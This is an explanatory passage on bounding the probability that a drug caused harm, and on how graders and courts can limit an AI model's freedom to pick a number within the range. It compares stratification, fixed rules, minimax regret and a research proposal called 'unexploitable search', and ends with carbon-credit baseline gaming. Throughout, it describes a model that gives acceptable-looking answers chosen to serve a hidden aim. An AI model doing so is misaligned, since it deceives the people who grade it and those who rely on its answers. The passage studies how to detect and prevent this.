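Withheld studies are harder to recognise as tests than simulations are, because the drugs, counts and disputes are real. The grader can mix them into ordinary work and use them to check the simulations. Suppose a model's answers in the simulated trials appear too low by a fifth of the range. If the withheld studies show the same error, the grader has some reason to raise the model's other answers by that amount. If they show that the model answers too high, the grader has no basis for a correction. Raising every answer by a fifth of the range would change the total for the 400 claims in the earlier example by £32 million, and this change would be a mistake if the bias did not carry over to those claims.

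## Taking the choice of number away from the model

A grader who can't measure a model's bias can still limit the model's choice of number. More data can narrow the range the model chooses from, a fixed rule can pick the number instead, and a court can sometimes decide from the range alone.

### Splitting the trial into groups

Suppose the headache trial recorded each patient's age, and half the patients in each arm were over 40. The overall headache rates are still 60% and 40%, but the rates differ between the two age groups.

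| | Over 40 | Under 40 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache rate with the drug | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Headache rate without it | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Share harmed | 70% to 80% | 0% to 30% | 35% to 55% |
| PN | 0.78 to 0.89 | 0 to 1 | 0.58 to 0.92 |

As in the earlier gene example, averaging the harmed shares of the two groups narrows the range for all patients. The answer of 0.4, which used to earn full credit, is now provably wrong. The answer of 1/3, which follows from monotonicity, is also provably wrong, because the drug must protect at least 30% of the younger patients.

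*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) derives the general formulas and shows that this narrowing needs no further assumption. Each bound is the largest or smallest of several candidate values, and dividing people into groups allows the best candidate to differ from group to group instead of applying one to everyone. The characteristic used to form the groups doesn't have to influence who takes the drug. Xie and Li add that separate tables for different characteristics, such as age and sex, together narrow the range even if no published table combines them.

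Dawid and colleagues use the range for a patient's own group if the court knows her characteristic, and a weighted average over the groups if it doesn't. A patient known to be over 40 wins her case because her PN is at least 0.78. For a patient known to be under 40, the range is 0 to 1, wider than the 1/3 to 1 that applied before anyone looked at age.

### Whoever picks the groups can steer too

Suppose the patient who sues is over 40 and has a history of migraine. Half the patients in each age group have such a history. Among all migraine sufferers, the headache rate was 60% both with and without the drug. Among those over 40, it was 90% with the drug and 40% without it.

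| Group used for the patient | PN |
|---|---|
| Over 40 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Migraine sufferers | 0 to 0.67 |
| Migraine sufferers over 40 | 0.56 to 0.67 |

Every row is correct for its group. Her lawyer would choose the first row and the manufacturer's lawyer the second, so a model that picked the group could favour either side without making an arithmetic error. The third row uses everything known about her, and she still wins, but by less than her lawyer would suggest.

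Adding characteristics without limit doesn't solve the problem, because the groups become too small. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would make 1,024 groups, about one for each treated patient. Small groups also make the range falsely narrow, because the formulas take the largest or smallest of several noisy figures. If a grader divided the original trial at random into 100 groups of 20, half of them treated, the calculated range for PN would shrink on average from 0.33–1 to about 0.37–0.86, even though random groups contain no information.

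Even one unnecessary characteristic can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 500 people, Kuroki and Cai estimated PN under the assumption that the exposure never prevents the outcome. The standard error was 0.084 when they used one well-chosen characteristic and 0.106 when they added a second that had no further bearing on the outcome. A grader should therefore fix a short list of characteristics before seeing the results, and should not let the model propose the list afterwards.

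### A number chosen by a fixed rule

Even with all the available data, a range of possible answers usually remains. The grader can announce a rule that turns any range into one number, so that each question has a single correct answer and the model only has to calculate it. The grader must choose the rule before seeing the case, because otherwise the grader could pick a rule that gives a preferred answer.

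The simplest rule takes the midpoint of the bounds. Another uses the maximum-entropy mix of response types, which is the most even mix the data allow. When the two headache rates are the only constraints, this mix makes each patient's two outcomes independent, so the estimated share of patients harmed is 36%.

The Gumbel-max model is a standard way to simulate chance. For each outcome, it adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the outcome's probability. The outcome with the highest total occurs. To find out what would have happened without the drug, the analyst keeps the same random numbers and changes only the probabilities. Taking away the drug makes "no headache" more likely, so some headaches disappear, but no patient who was free of headaches gets one. With two possible outcomes, the model therefore always implies monotonicity in the direction of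 the average effect, which puts PN at the bottom of its range.

| Rule | PN, whole trial | PN, trial split by age |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Each rule has its own bias. Maximum entropy doesn't account for the possibility that some people are prone to headaches whatever they take, which would lower PN. The Gumbel-max model keeps the imagined outcome as close as possible to the real one, so it attributes as little of the outcome to the cause as the data allow. The table also shows that a rule gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the groups.

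*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) criticises this closeness. Two research teams had used the Gumbel-max model to work out what a language model would have written if the prompt had been different. Beckers accepts that the method is useful for some purposes, such as comparing language models with fewer samples. But because it favours outputs that stay the same, it makes it harder to find a small change to the prompt that would have changed the output a great deal. His default is to run the model again on the new prompt and ignore what it wrote the first time. For the headache patient, that default gives the same PN of 0.6 as maximum entropy, so she wins under it but loses under the Gumbel-max model.

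A fixed rule can also change the total by more than a steering model would. Over the 400 claims in the earlier example, using the bottom of every range instead of the midpoint cuts the total by £80 million, five times the shift from steering. But both sides can see the rule and argue about it beforehand, and the model can't vary it from case to case.

### Spreading answers so that none serves a purpose

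Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have proposed a different remedy called unexploitable search. It addresses tasks with many acceptable answers, where a model could earn full reward and still pick answers that serve a hidden aim. Their example is a model that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically leaves out problems its users have overlooked. They want to train the model to spread its choices over the acceptable answers, so that it cannot use the selection to serve a hidden aim.

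Some existing training methods reward variety. They would solve the problem at their theoretical optimum, but the researchers expect this optimum to be unreachable for most tasks. A model that falls short of it can add variety that doesn't matter, such as by renaming variables in a program. A model asked about the headache trial could likewise vary its wording but still answer 1/3 every time.

The researchers therefore propose a game between two players, Alice and Bob:

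1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers as bad.
2. Alice answers the question without knowing the test.
3. If the test passes her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it fails her answer, Bob wins, provided he can produce an answer that scores about as well and passes.

In the headache trial, 67 values of PN are acceptable when rounded to two decimal places. With unlimited computing power, Bob does best by picking one of the 67 at random and failing all the others. If Alice favoured 0.34, Bob could win more often by picking among the values she neglects. Her only safe plan is to give all 67 equally often.

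One critic argued in the online discussion of the proposal that the game could make a good model worse. If Bob can use a test for harmful answers, he can also use its opposite, and Alice would then have to give harmful answers about half the time, even if she would otherwise give none. The researchers replied that the two tests are not symmetrical, because an answer that is harmful in many ways at once tends to score badly, so a well-behaved model is already close to the equilibrium. That reply may hold for computer code, but it doesn't help with PN, where "below one half" and "above one half" are exact opposites and neither is harmful in itself.

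The same critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a person would have written, arguing that harmful answers often look odd to people. The researchers objected that this would limit the model to human ability and require a steady supply of human demonstrations. For PN, it would also teach the model people's habits, including assuming monotonicity.

No published test of the game appears to exist. The researchers say it is unclear whether the game would work with limited computing power and data. They describe an experiment that would persuade them. It would train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and check whether the flaws fall back to their normal rate.

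Bounds on PN don't require any of this training, because the grader can compute the range and draw a number from it at random. Over the 400 claims, these draws would typically move the total by only £2.3 million from the midpoint total. But the headache patient would have a 75% chance of winning, and another patient with identical evidence might lose. The draws also average out to the midpoint, so they have the same bias.

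### Deciding from the range

A court needs a verdict more than a value of PN. Suppose that compensating a patient whose headache the drug did not cause is as bad as refusing one whose headache it did cause, and give each error a loss of 1. The expected loss from compensating is then 1 − PN, and the expected loss from refusing is PN. The regret of a decision is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the decision the court would have made had it known PN.

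| Decision | Regret if PN is 1/3 | Regret if PN is 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The minimax regret rule chooses the decision with the smaller maximum regret, so the court pays. If the court can pay part of the claim, it can lower the maximum regret further by paying three quarters, which has a regret of 1/4 at either end of the range. The model supplies only the two ends, and the grader can check both.

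A worst-case rule uses the same range but compares the highest cost of each decision, here 2/3 for paying and 1 for refusing, so it also favors paying. The worst-case and minimax regret rules give different results if a wrongful payment is 1.75 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The highest cost of paying is then 1.17, so the worst-case rule favors refusing. Paying still has the lower maximum regret, at 0.83, so minimax regret still favors paying.

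A Bayesian court would average PN over its prior and, if wrongly paying and wrongly refusing were equally bad, pay when the average exceeded 0.5. It would pay if it used the prior of the earlier analyst who considered every value equally likely, which gives an average of 0.67. It would refuse if it used the prior of the analyst who doubted that the drug protects many people, because the average is then 0.47. If a model supplied the prior, it could again choose any number within the range.

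Minimax regret needs no prior, but choosing it is still a convention. With two options and costs of this kind, it always gives the same verdict as the midpoint. A court that read the burden of proof strictly would pay only if the whole range lay above one half, so it would reject the patient's claim. The legislature or the court has to choose among these rules, and should do so before anyone knows which side will benefit.

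Some decisions don't depend on the unknown share at all. Li and Pearl assign a payoff to each of the four response types and show that the total depends on PNS only through one coefficient:

harmed payoff + protected payoff − affected-either-way payoff − affected-neither-way payoff

A health service is deciding whether to give everyone the drug. If each headache caused counts as −1, each headache prevented as +1, and the other two types as 0, the coefficient on PNS is zero, so the drug produces a loss of 0.2 per patient whatever the value of PNS. If a headache caused counts twice as much as one prevented, the loss is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the service still shouldn't use the drug. A model asked for this decision can't change it by choosing a different value of PNS within the bounds.

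### Baselines for forest carbon credits

In forest conservation, people with money at stake chose counterfactual numbers within permitted rules. REDD+ projects protect tropical forest and sell carbon credits, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. A project gets more credits if it has a higher baseline, which is an estimate of how much forest would have been lost without the project. For years, project developers calculated their own baselines using methods approved by the certifier Verra.

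In *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) rebuilt the baselines of four projects in seven ways each, using the four main approved methods.

| Project | Lowest rebuilt baseline (hectares lost) | Highest | Official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 4,547 |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 8,735 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 66,896 |
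| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 26,528 |

On average, a project's highest rebuilt baseline was more than 14 times its lowest, and 23 of the 28 were below the official figure. For the Brazilian project's first five years, one approved method gave a baseline of 320 or 8,713 hectares, depending only on which algorithm drew the deforestation risk map. Checks on these maps were weak. In an earlier review of nine projects, the best map had an accuracy score of 11.7% and three scored below 1%, yet all nine passed. Four projects are a small sample, and some of the differences come from the data used, but a developer could clearly have multiplied its credits without breaking a rule.

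Later comparisons with unprotected forest suggest that the official baselines were much too high. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 project sites in six countries with combinations of unprotected areas that had lost forest at a similar rate before the projects began. Only six sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison supported only 5.5 million, or about 6%. The study gives three possible reasons for the gap, without establishing how much each contributed: poor forecasting, baselines that stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation, which it calls "gaming".

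Verra called the work "patently unreliable". *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case against it, arguing that the satellite data missed much of the deforestation and that 24 of 30 sets of comparison areas failed standard tests. For the Congolese project, which protects dense rainforest, three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna and the fourth was over 600 km away. Dropping one step of the method reversed the result for seven sites. These are serious objections to the figures for single projects. The calculation errors reported in the paper matter less, since correcting them raises the supported share only from 6.1% to 9.8%. The developers' own choices were open to similar complaints, because the official reference area for the same Congolese project was about 650 km away, in a region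 that appears to be more populated and closer to markets.

More recent work supports the main finding but is more favorable to the projects. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Thirty-six of the projects had slowed deforestation, but together the 44 had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided loss as the evaluations supported (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio was about 4. Inside the projects, the satellite data used in several of the evaluations detected more deforestation than the developers' own data, which counts against the first of Mitchard and colleagues' objections. The main causes of over-crediting appear to be reference areas that were easier to reach than the projects, and forecasts that exaggerated future losses.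 The six evaluations are not fully independent of one another, and some researchers worked on both the evaluations and the synthesis.

Critics could still say that the comparisons overlook local threats to the forests that became projects. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The 23 projects they studied had claimed 3.9 times the estimated effect overall, although five had claimed too little. Even a factor three times as influential as accessibility, the strongest one they could measure, would leave six projects with exaggerated claims.

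These checks were possible because a baseline describes the average loss over an area. Similar forest elsewhere can help estimate that average, but no comparison group can do the same for PN.

Verra has since taken much of the choice away from developers. Under the method it released in November 2023, independent contractors map deforestation risk across a whole jurisdiction, and the baseline is derived from the jurisdiction's historical average. Swinfield and colleagues welcome the change but consider it insufficient, because later deforestation can differ greatly from past averages, and jurisdictions may join just when they expect deforestation to fall.

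California's forest programme shows how developers can exploit a baseline they don't set. For most of its projects, the baseline depends on the average carbon stock of the surrounding region. According to *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, some developers placed projects on land where the regional average poorly represented the tree species. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimates that 29.4% of the credits it analysed were excess. A model could exploit a fixed rule for PN in a similar way if it helped decide which claims go to court or which patient characteristics a trial records, even if it never supplied a value of PN itself.
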